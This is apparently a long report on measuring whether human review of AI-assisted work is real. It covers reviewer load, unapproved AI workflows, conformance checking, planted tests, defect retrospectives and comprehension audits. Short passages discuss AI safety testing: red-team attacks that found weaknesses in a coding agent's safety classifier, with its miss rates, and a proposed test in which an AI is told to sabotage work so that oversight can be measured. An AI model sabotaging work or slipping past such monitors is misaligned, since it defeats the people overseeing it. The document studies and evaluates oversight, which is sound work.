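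Reviewer load is the number of reviews per person in a given period, and it can be useful even without reliable timestamps. ProPublica reported that one Cigna medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Over about 40 eight-hour working days, that is less than ten seconds per claim, even if the director did nothing else. This calculation relies on the count, which Cigna declined to discuss in detail, and not on the disputed 1.2 seconds.

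Dashboards should break down review load by day or even by hour. A handler who reviews 300 drafts a month has plenty of time for each if the reviews are spread evenly, but if 140 of them were done on the last Friday, a seven-hour day allowed at most three minutes for each. The same figures can easily become a productivity target, as at Cigna, where medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases.

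A fast review is legitimate when the reviewer could do everything the rule requires in the time. Five seconds is enough to check that the number plate on a quote matches the policy, but not to judge whether €1,900 is a fair price for a door. Rejecting an obviously wrong draft, such as a payment to the wrong driver, also takes only a moment, so the insurer should measure approvals and rejections separately. (For Cigna's doctors, signing a refusal meant approving what the software proposed.)

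Cigna's defence has some force. If the task is only to confirm that a diagnosis code is not on a published list, a glance may be enough, and it isn't obvious why a doctor has to do it. ProPublica notes that the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid have a system that automatically blocks payment of wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject claims on medical grounds. But Cigna's plans promised a medical judgement. An organisation that believes a quick check is enough should write that into the rule, so that nobody relies on a fuller review that isn't taking place.

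### What a missing reviewer can mean

The insurer's 45 drafts could have several causes, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Understaffing is the likely explanation if most of the 19 drafts whose reviewers never acted date from the last week of the month, when the queue is longest. Reviewers would probably also spend less time on the other drafts that week. Reminders won't help much, because the insurer needs more reviewers or fewer required reviews, and both have drawbacks. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that having doctors manually review each refusal would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

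When ownership is unclear, drafts tend to have no assigned reviewer. For example, all 14 of the insurer's unassigned drafts might be motorcycle claims, which moved to a new team in the spring. The software still sends them to the old team's shared mailbox, and each team assumes the other is checking them. Naming an owner in the registry and correcting the routing would fix this, and may take an afternoon.

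Sometimes a review rule is unnecessary. Suppose handlers in every team skip the check on windscreen replacements. The insurer pays a contract price of €1,050 for these, so a second reader has little to judge, and the insurer could reasonably exempt them. Before it does, it should recheck a random sample of these claims, including some that nobody reviewed, because a low override rate isn't enough to justify the exemption.

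Evasion is more likely if the cases involve one person, a second login or unusual hours. The most effective form, splitting a payment, doesn't appear among the 45. A handler who splits €1,900 into two payments of €950 never triggers the rule, so neither payment is among the 1,200 drafts that needed a check. To find split payments, the insurer has to search all payments for claims where several small amounts add up to more than €1,000. It should then ask for an explanation before accusing anyone. The handler may have been stealing, or may have wanted a driver to get the money before the weekend because no second reader was available on a Friday afternoon.

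## Unapproved workflows

The insurer can search for split payments because every payment goes through its accounts, whether or not the handler followed the rules. AI work that nobody approved may leave no such trail. To find it, the insurer has to look in records it keeps for other reasons or ask its staff.

### Tool, purpose, steps and version

Suppose the registry has one entry for the claims agent. The entry names the model version and the list of repair prices the agent uses, and limits the agent to drafting decisions on motor claims. For large payments it sets out four steps: request, AI draft, review, release. Work can depart from such a registry in four ways:

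- An unknown tool: a handler uses a free chatbot to summarise a driver's medical report.
- An approved tool with an unapproved purpose: a team leader has the claims agent rank applicants for a job.
- An approved workflow with a step skipped: a handler releases €1,900 before anyone has reviewed the draft.
- An approved workflow with a changed model or changed data: the supplier replaces the model, or somebody connects the agent to last year's repair prices.

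The team leader uses the usual agent and login to rank applicants, but the EU AI Act can class AI systems used in employment as high-risk. When the price list changes, the handlers work exactly as before and may not know it has changed. Different people cause these problems, and they show up in different records, so the insurer should count them separately. It also shouldn't add skipped reviews to its count of missing reviewers, because that would count the same payment twice.

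A dashboard can identify unapproved workflows only if the registry records precisely what the organisation approved. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) presents a design for security teams, who search a company's logs for signs of an attack. An AI proposes a search, and software then checks that the data it refers to exists, fits the search to an approved template and limits its time and size. A person approves sensitive searches, and the software logs each step. The searches can't change any data, but a very broad one can expose personal details or run up a large bill. A search outside the templates would therefore be an unapproved workflow, even if it used an approved tool. De La Cruz and colleagues claim only that the design is plausible and ready for testing, not that it has worked in real companies.

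### Comparing traces with the registry

The simplest check, which AI Trust OS uses, is to look up the agent ID in each trace and raise a flag if it isn't in the registry. Bandara and colleagues describe how programmers create unregistered systems. Someone calls a model through a personal or team API key (a password that lets one program use another company's service), the experiment works, and it becomes part of a product without a review. They argue that traces provide a fuller inventory of AI systems than any list people maintain by hand. That may be true of systems that send traces, but a programmer who tries out a new model over a weekend may not have set up logging yet, and a handler who opens a chatbot in a web browser won't set it up at all.

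This check doesn't catch a registered agent being used for an unapproved purpose. The insurer can instead look for runs that don't fit the agent's approved purpose. Every proper run of the claims agent has a claim number, so if 180 of last month's 10,000 runs have none, somebody should find out what they were for, though some will be tests. This is less intrusive than reading what staff typed, which privacy law may restrict. But it misses unapproved requests made inside a real claim, such as a handler asking the agent to guess from a driver's name where the family comes from, because those runs have claim numbers too.

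To find a changed model, the insurer compares the model in each trace with the version in the registry. This fails if the supplier always uses the same name for its newest version, since the trace looks the same before and after the change. In that case, the insurer can run the same 50 old claims through the agent every week and see whether the drafts change. To detect changed data, it can store a fingerprint of the price list, a short code computed from the file's contents, which changes whenever the file does. Prices change often, so the registry also has to specify which changes need a new approval. Otherwise the insurer will get a flag for every routine update and soon ignore them all.

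### Network and spending records

A company's network logs list the outside services that its computers contact. The company can compare them with a list of known AI services to see which teams use a chatbot, when, and how much data they send. The logs usually don't show what the chatbot was used for. They also miss AI use on private phones connected to a mobile network, and they may not distinguish an AI feature inside approved software from the rest of the product if both use the same addresses.

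Spending records, such as invoices, card payments and expense claims, are a good way to find subscriptions but a poor way to find free tools. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey in 47 countries, found that 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, and only 18% used public tools they paid for. An insurer that searched only its expense claims would miss most of this use.

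A supplier's bill can also reveal unrecorded use of an approved service. Suppose the supplier charges the insurer for 90 million tokens in a month, and the run records add up to 70 million. If the bill and the records count tokens the same way, the other 20 million came from unrecorded runs, perhaps made with a team's API key. Use through a personal key would not appear on the bill.

### Conformance checking

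Conformance checking compares the recorded steps of each case with the approved sequence. It comes from process mining, a field that uses logs to study how work is done. The usual method, alignment, matches as many steps as possible between the two sequences without changing their order. Each step that appears in only one sequence adds one point to the case's deviation score.

For a payment with no review, the approved path is request, AI draft, review, release, and the record contains request, AI draft, release. Three steps match and the review has no partner, so the cost is 1. The worst possible alignment matches nothing, which leaves all four approved steps and all three recorded steps without a partner and costs 7. The fitness of the record is

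$$1 - \frac{\text{cost of the best alignment}}{\text{cost of the worst alignment}} = 1 - \frac{1}{7} \approx 0.86$$

A payment that went out without its only check scored 0.86, which looks fairly good. Other records scored with the same calculation show that the score has little to do with risk.

| Recorded steps | Cost | Worst case | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, draft, review, release | 0 | 8 | 1.00 |
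| Request, request, draft, review, release | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Draft, review, release | 1 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Request, draft, release | 1 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Request, draft, release, review | 2 | 8 | 0.75 |

A payment with no review gets the same score as one where the software failed to log the request. A late review gets a lower score than no review, because it loses one point for being missing from its expected place and another for appearing in the wrong one. If the insurer ranked its teams by fitness, a team that checked its payments a day late would rank below a team that never checked them.

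Averages make this worse. If 32 of 1,200 drafts lack a review and the other records are perfect, the average fitness is 0.996. If all 1,200 lacked only a review, it would still be 0.86. A missing review lowers fitness even less in longer workflows. With 20 approved steps, a record that lacks only the review has a fitness of 0.97.

The insurer can set a higher penalty for skipping the review. If that penalty is 10 points and every other penalty is one, the fitness of the record without a review falls from 0.86 to 0.38, but the average over the 1,200 drafts is still 0.98. It is better to report how many cases lack each step and leave the average off the dashboard.

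Conformance checking is more useful for finding sequences that nobody thought to forbid. Suppose a handler avoids a review by asking the agent for new drafts until one comes in below €1,000. That draft needs no second reader, so the count of missing reviewers stays at zero. But the record shows one request, five drafts and a release, which doesn't match any approved path. The insurer can list the most common mismatches each month and read a few cases of each. As with missing reviews, it first has to rule out lost log entries. Conformance checking won't detect a changed model or price list, because the steps stay the same.

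### Estimating what both searches missed

Unapproved work is most likely where logging is weakest. A team without an approved AI tool has no run records and more reason to look for a tool itself, so its members may be using whatever they find on the internet. People who know they are breaking a rule also have a reason to choose a tool that the company can't see. Suppose the dashboard shows three unapproved workflows in the claims department, where run records cover nearly all AI use, and none in marketing, where they cover a fifth. Marketing probably has the bigger problem. The dashboard should therefore show an estimate of how much AI use the run records cover beside any indicator of unapproved work.

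Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how much two incomplete searches have both missed. Ecologists use it to count animals: they catch some, mark them, let them go, and see how many in a second catch have marks. For the insurer, suppose network logs find 60 unapproved workflows and a staff survey finds 40, with 24 on both lists. The logs therefore found 24 of the 40 workflows in the survey, or 60%. If they found 60% of all unapproved workflows, the total is

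$$\frac{60 \times 40}{24} = 100$$

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different workflows, which leaves about 24 that neither search found. This estimate is rough because the counts are small. A standard 95% interval for the total is about 81 to 118, which means the searches missed about 5 to 42 workflows.

This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a workflow reported in the survey is as likely as any other to appear in the network logs. In practice this assumption often fails in a way that makes the estimate too low. Staff who want to hide their use of a chatbot leave it out of the survey and use their phones instead of their office computers, so both searches mostly find the workflows that staff think are harmless. Suppose there are 160 unapproved workflows, but 60 are on private phones and their users won't admit to them. Both searches can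 then find only the other 100, so they could produce the same lists as before and the same estimate of 100.

The estimate can also be too high. If the insurer surveys mainly people who work from home, and the network logs cover mainly the office, few workflows will be on both lists. With an overlap of 12 instead of 24, the estimate doubles to 200. Poor matching also raises the estimate. The survey may list "letters to garages" and the network log only the address of a chatbot, and somebody has to decide whether they are the same workflow. If that person misses four of the 24 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 120. Workflows that start or stop between the two searches also reduce the overlap.

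A third list, such as spending records, lets the insurer check whether any two lists overlap more than expected, but it doesn't help with work that no search can find. Once the insurer has checked its matches, it should treat 100 as a likely minimum, because hidden use is probably the larger problem.

### What employees report

The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey is one of the larger independent sources on how often staff use AI in ways their employers haven't approved. The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), and the findings about work come from more than 32,000 employees (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events* page). KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, has a commercial interest in companies worrying about AI, but the university's researchers led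 the design, data collection and analysis (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, *Trust in AI Global Insights 2025 Australia Snapshot*, 2025).

In the survey, 58% of employees said they regularly used AI at work, which could mean as little as once every few months. Only about two in five said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know. Of those who used AI, 48% had put company information, such as financial or customer data, into a public tool (14% rarely and 34% at least sometimes). More than half (56%) had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

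These figures don't measure the share of staff with an unapproved workflow, because some employers allow free public tools and others have no policy that staff could break. The 56% may be the most useful number for an organisation with a registry, because it suggests that many people would not know whether their own use is registered.

While 47% of employees also said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, 63% said they had seen or heard of colleagues doing so. The researchers think people under-reported their own misuse, even though the survey was anonymous. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because several people may have seen the same colleague.

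The most striking result concerns bans. Putting company information or copyrighted material into public tools was most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI:

| Employer's policy on generative AI | Share who had uploaded such material |
|---|---|
| Bans it | 67% |
| Guides its use | 56% |
| Employee doesn't know | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

The researchers suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. The table is weak evidence for this, because its percentages seem to be shares of the employees who use AI, which would exclude those who obey a ban. In a hypothetical company of 100 employees that bans AI, 21 might use it anyway, and 14 of them might upload company data. In a company of the same size without a policy, 60 might use AI, and 20 of them might upload data. Fewer people upload data under the ban, but they make up a larger share of AI users (67% compared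 with 33%).

Some employees do obey bans on AI. Among employees who never used AI at work, 14% said one reason was that the tools were not approved or allowed. That is about 4% of all employees, but many of the others are not subject to a ban. Companies may also ban AI because they have already caught staff uploading data, or because their data is unusually sensitive. Finding out whether a ban works would require measuring uploads in the same companies before and after it.

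The survey is a poor guide to an insurer's own rate. The answers are almost two years old and mostly about chatbots, rather than agents that can act on other systems. Use also varied widely by country, with 72% of employees in emerging economies using AI regularly, compared with 49% in advanced ones. An insurer that wants its own figure should run an anonymous survey and ask about tasks as well as tools. If it also wants to match the answers with its network logs, it has to ask for each respondent's department, which would nearly identify the respondent in a team of four.

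### Private messages at financial firms

Financial firms in the United States have had a similar problem with text messages. Rule 17a-4(b)(4) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or themselves) to keep the originals of communications about their business for at least three years, as Mondaq's *WhatsApp All Over Again* explains. Investment advisers have a similar duty for messages about their recommendations and advice. Firms therefore archived messages on approved systems and banned business messages on anything else. Employees still sent them from their own phones, and lawyers call these messages "off-channel".

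The first big case came to light while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2021) was investigating trades at JPMorgan. The CFTC had demanded certain messages from the bank. A third party then supplied messages showing that JPMorgan's traders had been using personal texts and WhatsApp. Some of these were messages the bank should have handed over. When CFTC staff raised the matter, JPMorgan told them it was aware of widespread and longstanding use of unapproved channels.

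JPMorgan paid the CFTC $75 million and the SEC $125 million over business messages that employees sent outside its approved systems. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the bank admitted that the practice was firm-wide and that employees hadn't hidden it from one another. Managing directors and other supervisors responsible for enforcing the policy did it too. A dashboard built on the bank's message archive would have shown none of this, because the archive contained only messages sent through the approved systems.

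The SEC then had other firms collect messages from the personal phones of a sample of junior and senior bankers and traders. The SEC (2022) found off-channel messages at all 16 firms it charged that September, which agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion in total. Eight groups of very different sizes each paid $125 million, so the penalties don't show how many messages each had failed to keep.

Later cases reached smaller firms. Senvest, an investment adviser, paid $6.5 million even though it had banned texting about business on personal phones. Its employees had sent and received thousands of such messages between 2019 and 2021, and some had set their phones to delete messages automatically. According to JD Supra, the SEC pointed out that Senvest had never checked the phones to see whether employees were following the policy. Another 26 firms settled in August 2024 for between $400,000 and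 $50 million each. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Net 26 More Settlements* notes that three of them paid much less than they otherwise would have because they had reported themselves.

The SEC changed course after the new administration took office in January 2025. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026) reports that the SEC had brought no similar actions between then and March 2026. That month, according to Nicodemus (2026), Commissioner Mark Uyeda told investment advisers that the SEC would no longer prioritise cases about off-channel messages alone. In April the SEC (2026) said that its 95 actions since the 2022 fiscal year, which led to $2.3 billion in penalties, had identified no direct harm to investors and were a misallocation of resources.

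Firms still have a duty to keep messages. The SEC has refused to undo earlier settlements, and it kept an off-channel charge in a fraud case against the broker-dealer Arete. Arete argued that the rule was too vague because it covers messages about a firm's "business as such", a phrase no court had defined. In February 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the charge, writing that "the rules say what they say". FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, also continued to fine firms during 2025, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, and Choe and Patrone mention a $750,000 fine in January 2026.

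ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had scheduled two record-keeping proposals for October, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test. Neither proposal would change a firm's duties until the SEC had taken comments and adopted a final rule.

### Unmet needs or misconduct

One view of the messaging cases is that the rule didn't fit how people work. Clients send texts, and a banker who answers only by archived email may lose them. The strongest evidence is how widespread the practice was. If employees at every level of all 16 firms text openly, including those who are supposed to stop it, bad character is an unlikely explanation. Uyeda and a fellow commissioner, Hester Peirce, wrote in 2024 that firms did not seem to have "an achievable path to compliance". Radical Compliance wrote in *Another Take on Messaging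 Apps* that they had raised a fair question. Trade bodies, whose members paid the fines, agree. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's association, called the penalties "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) and asked for new rules.

The other view is that employees knew the rule and broke it, and that this did damage. JPMorgan acknowledged that its failures had deprived the SEC of evidence for long periods, and in some instances permanently. This weakens the SEC's later point that no direct harm to investors was identified in the cases. Investigators can't tell whether a deleted message involved misconduct, so if they depend on such messages they will tend to find no harm, whether or not there was any. In the Arete case, the SEC alleges that salespeople used texts to conceal how they were soliciting investors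 for what turned out to be a fraudulent oil and gas offering. Automatic deletion, as on some phones at Senvest, is also hard to explain as a service to clients.

Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) describes a firm that had already met the need, which makes the firm a good test of the first view. It told staff in 2008 not to use unapproved channels, set up an archived texting system in 2017 and required everyone to have a company phone from 2020. It still ended up in a settlement. So an approved alternative doesn't necessarily end the practice. But the settlement doesn't show how far the practice had shrunk, and a few hundred stray texts a year would be very different from the firm-wide habit at JPMorgan.

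The unmet-need view is probably right about most people who use AI at work without approval, but wrong about some of the most dangerous cases. An employee who has no approved tool, doesn't know the policy and uses a free chatbot to shorten a letter is not much like a salesperson hiding a deal. But the driver whose medical report is now on an outside company's servers is no safer because the employee meant well. Neither view covers the fear of being left behind for not using AI, which 48% of employees in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey reported. That fear may explain some unapproved use better than gaps in the approved tools do.

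As with bypasses, the insurer can start to see which explanation fits its staff by checking whether the use is common across teams or limited to one person. A more direct test is to give one team an approved tool for the same work and see whether its use of the free chatbot falls. If 40 handlers used the chatbot before and ten still do three months later, about 30 mainly needed a tool, and somebody should ask the other ten what the new one lacks. Network logs are better than a survey here, because handlers who have just received a new tool have a strong incentive to say they've stopped using the old one.

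## Tests of whether a recorded review was real

An approval in the run record shows only that somebody with the right login pressed a button, and in a nominal review that is all that happened. Very short review times or a drop in comments, as in the code review data, can suggest that a review was nominal but can't prove it.

To learn more, the insurer needs evidence from outside its records. It can plant a known error and see whether the reviewer catches it, recheck finished work and count the faults reviewers missed, or ask the people who approved the work to explain it.

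### Permission prompts and plans in Claude Code

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of auto mode. The company thinks a rate that high suggests many users click without reading. But like the override rate, the approval rate depends on how many outputs were bad, and most of the commands an agent proposes are routine. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reads every prompt carefully should approve more than 97%. The figure also leaves out users who have switched the prompts off.

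Users behave differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. A plan comes up once per task and is about what the user wants done, while permission prompts can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day. The rejections show that users are willing to refuse, but not that they would notice a dangerous command, since people often reject a plan just because they'd prefer a different approach.

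### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also ran a planted test, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

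The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% (six of 116) of those it missed. Because that second figure rests on so few refusals, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Even so, testers seem to have helped least where their review was most needed.

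Testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Part of the drop could reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

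The artificial setting could have pushed the result either way. The testers had none of their own code to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, but people who know they are being watched also tend to take more care. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment. Without those figures, a high catch rate is hard to judge, because a checker could catch every dangerous command by refusing all commands.

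Some evidence comes from real sessions in May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions only. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

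Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product, and customers get more out of an agent that stops less often to ask. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted in August 2026 that people tire of confirming actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past auto mode. He also wanted more independent confirmation of a separate claim, that auto mode had stopped every attack hidden in material the agent reads. It would be a mistake to apply the 13.6% to claims handlers or doctors. But a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for the setting alone to explain, and it is good evidence that a long run of routine prompts uses people's attention poorly.

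### Whether an automated check is a reviewer

If Maria's insurer counted a classifier as the second handler, its count of missing reviewers would fall to zero even if nobody had read a draft. The classifier in Claude Code is better described as a safeguard, because it checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, not for the quality of the work. A similar check at the insurer might stop a payment to an unknown bank account, but it wouldn't flag €1,900 as too little for the door unless somebody built it to compare repair prices.

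An AI reviewer also can't take responsibility for a decision. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can help people but can't replace human understanding until somebody proves it adequate. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their business runs on.

None of this is a reason to prefer a tired person to a good classifier for stopping dangerous commands. The insurer could have the classifier do the repetitive checks and the handler judge the claim, and record each in a separate field. The classifier needs planted tests too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with examples designed to find its weaknesses, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of the attacks before the changes and 7% afterwards. Because the examples targeted its weaknesses, neither figure is an error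 rate for ordinary work.

### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airports run planted tests on a large scale. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the security screener reports the threat, the software displays a message that it was fake. The software logs every hit and miss. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work.

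The technique is partly a response to how bad people are at finding rare things. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people miss a larger share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, and that they look at fewer objects in each image. As its agent improves, the insurer may face the same problem. If wrong drafts fall from one in ten to one in 100, handlers could become less likely to spot the ones that remain.

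Planted targets can counteract this, within limits. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens full of letters for a T, which appeared on 10% of the ordinary screens. They found more of these Ts, without many more false alarms, when the researchers added 50 screens that always had a T and pointed it out afterwards. In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes that resembled the targets planted most often.

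If the insurer plants only wrong amounts, its handlers may learn to check amounts and still miss payments to the wrong driver, even as their test scores rise. Becker and colleagues used letters on a screen, which are far simpler than claims, and they leave open whether varied examples from one category would help people find the whole category.

Catch rates can also rise because people reject more of everything. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two arrangements with the same workload, in which volunteers searched images for simulated tumours. In one, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and the time saved was spent on extra images that all contained tumours, raising the share of images with tumours from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then checked whatever that person had marked. The planted images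 raised both the hit rate and the false alarms, with no convincing gain in people's ability to tell images with tumours from those without. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in clinics. The experiment had only about 14 initial readers per arrangement, none of them working radiologists, but the insurer can easily apply its main point by counting how many good drafts handlers reject as well as how many planted errors they catch.

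Fakes also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 projected images. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they found that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These faults affected 65% of the images of trays of loose items, compared with 8% of those of bags. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the fakes. If some had learned to spot badly merged images, that hit rate would be a poor guide to how they'd do with a real weapon.

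*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure and the 88% hit rate come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show how much fake threats inflate screeners' scores. The difference is still a reason not to treat a projection score as the detection rate for real threats.

The programme can also fail without anyone noticing. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that nearly 14% of airports had sent no projection results to the national database in the 2013 fiscal year. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had turned projection off for long periods on some new machines because of software problems. Some older machines couldn't upload results automatically, and staff hadn't sent them by hand. The TSA had no routine way to tell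 which airports' data were missing. In October 2016 it issued new procedures for collecting the results, according to GAO's follow-up.

The TSA also tested screeners by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. Local staff normally organised these tests. When a contractor repeated them at 40 airports, screeners performed worse at most of them, which suggested that the earlier scores had been too high. TSA officials suspected that screeners had known about some of the local tests. Small airports especially struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap between the local and contractor scores narrowed after headquarters discussed the results with the airports.

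Somebody outside the insurer's claims team should therefore create the planted drafts and keep them secret. The drafts should resemble real claims and cover several kinds of error, and the software must block their payment whatever the reviewer decides. Even then, the data will be limited. If handlers catch 12 of 20 planted errors in a month, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Three months at the same rate would narrow the range to 47% to 71%, which is enough to assess the control as a whole but not to rank individual handlers.

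### Comparing defects by level of review

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies that use AI to develop AI. Its discussion of human control centres on the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. The paper also separates the oversight that people perform from their capacity to perform it, because a company can have enough experts and still not use them.

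The insurer could measure a rough version in hours. If a proper check takes five minutes, 1,200 drafts need 100 hours a month. The handlers have 60 hours available, and according to the logs, drafts are open on their screens for only 30. The gap is at least 70 hours. More staff would cover 40 of those hours, but handlers already have the other 30 and don't use them for reviews. Like review times, hours are only an indirect measure of oversight.

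Chan and colleagues consider a permission list one of the easiest metrics to start with. It sets out what the AI may do and how much human approval each action needs. The insurer's registry already holds much of this information. Comparing each quarter's list with the last would show whether the agent is gaining powers faster than the company is adding reviewers. But Chan and colleagues warn that the list describes policy, and that in practice people may grant exceptions easily or approve actions without much thought.

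Retrospectives are better at detecting reviews that happened in name only. The company takes a random sample of AI-generated work and records what kind of human review each item had, how much AI helped with that review, which defects were found, when, and how serious they were. It then compares the share of defective items across the levels of review. If fully reviewed drafts contain as many errors as drafts that nobody read, the reviews probably catch few errors.

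This comparison can easily mislead, because organisations review their riskiest work most closely. In the following hypothetical month, the insurer's handlers glance at simple claims and study complex ones.

| | Simple claims, quick look | Complex claims, full review |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong before review | 20 | 40 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 2 (10%) | 30 (75%) |
| Wrong after review | 18 (1.8%) | 10 (5.0%) |

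The error rate after full review is nearly three times as high, although full review catches far more of the errors. A manager who saw only the bottom row might scrap full review. The insurer should compare reviews of similar claims or, better still, randomly assign some simple claims to full review and measure how many fewer errors remain.

Defects also have to be found before anyone can count them. Chan and colleagues note that existing tests may be better at finding human errors than AI errors, and that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in complicated work. They rate this method as harder to carry out than most of their other methods.

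They also propose a planted test in which a company instructs an AI to sabotage work in a copy of its real systems and measures how often its oversight catches the attempt. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mostly tests automated monitoring, not whether people understand the work. More broadly, they object that no such metric has a threshold at which somebody has to stop.

### Comprehension audits

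Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits at AI laboratories. An auditor would ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. If nobody could, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depends on the work.

The auditors, ideally from outside the company, choose a piece of work at random, for its importance, or because something suggests that people paid it too little attention. They study the code, experiments and decision records before telling the team, then meet the team soon afterwards so that it has little time to cram. The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They have to explain how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They must also say if they learned any of this after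 approving the work, because the audit is about what they understood at the time.

At least one person has to be able to answer for each important aspect. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field knows. The team passes, passes conditionally with a deadline for improvement, or fails, and can appeal to a review board. A whole unit can lose its right to release systems after repeated failures. Individuals face no penalty, which is meant to encourage honest answers.

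The laboratory can't audit everything, so it needs to know how many audits are enough. Let *p* be the share of work that would fail and *n* the number of audits. If the auditors choose at random and the results are independent, the chance that every audit passes is (1−*p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. At a failure rate of 5%, 17 audits give only a 58% chance, and 90 are needed to reach 99%. A few audits per quarter can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding but will often miss an occasional one. To find rarer failures, Bodkin and colleagues would use warning signs to choose some audits.

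The 99% chance that 17 audits find a failure assumes that the auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 90%. It also depends on how they choose the sample. Suppose a quarter of the teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of it. Auditing one piece of work from each of 17 teams would still give a 99% chance, but auditing four or five pieces from each of four teams would give only 68%, because every audit of the same team would have the same result.

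Even if all 17 audits pass, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits in a real laboratory, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. Few people are qualified to run the audits, and auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access have a reason to be lenient. Staff could also be blamed for a pace of work that their managers set. The proposal includes outside oversight of the auditors, protection from retaliation and collective responsibility to limit these risks, but only a trial would show whether these measures work. Audits may make staff more careful even before anyone fails one. The paper cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

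Maria's insurer could use a much smaller version. The day after an approval, an auditor could ask the second handler to spend ten minutes explaining, without the agent, why €1,900 was a fair price and what in the photographs supported it. The handler may have forgotten details after dozens of claims, so the auditor should ask about the reasoning and let the handler consult the file.

### Choosing between the tests

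| | Main cost | Delay | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted test | Creating realistic errors and keeping them secret | Hours or days | Whether reviewers catch other kinds of error |
| Retrospective | Rechecking a sample and agreeing on what counts as a defect | Weeks or months | Defects nobody has found, or what caused a difference between groups |
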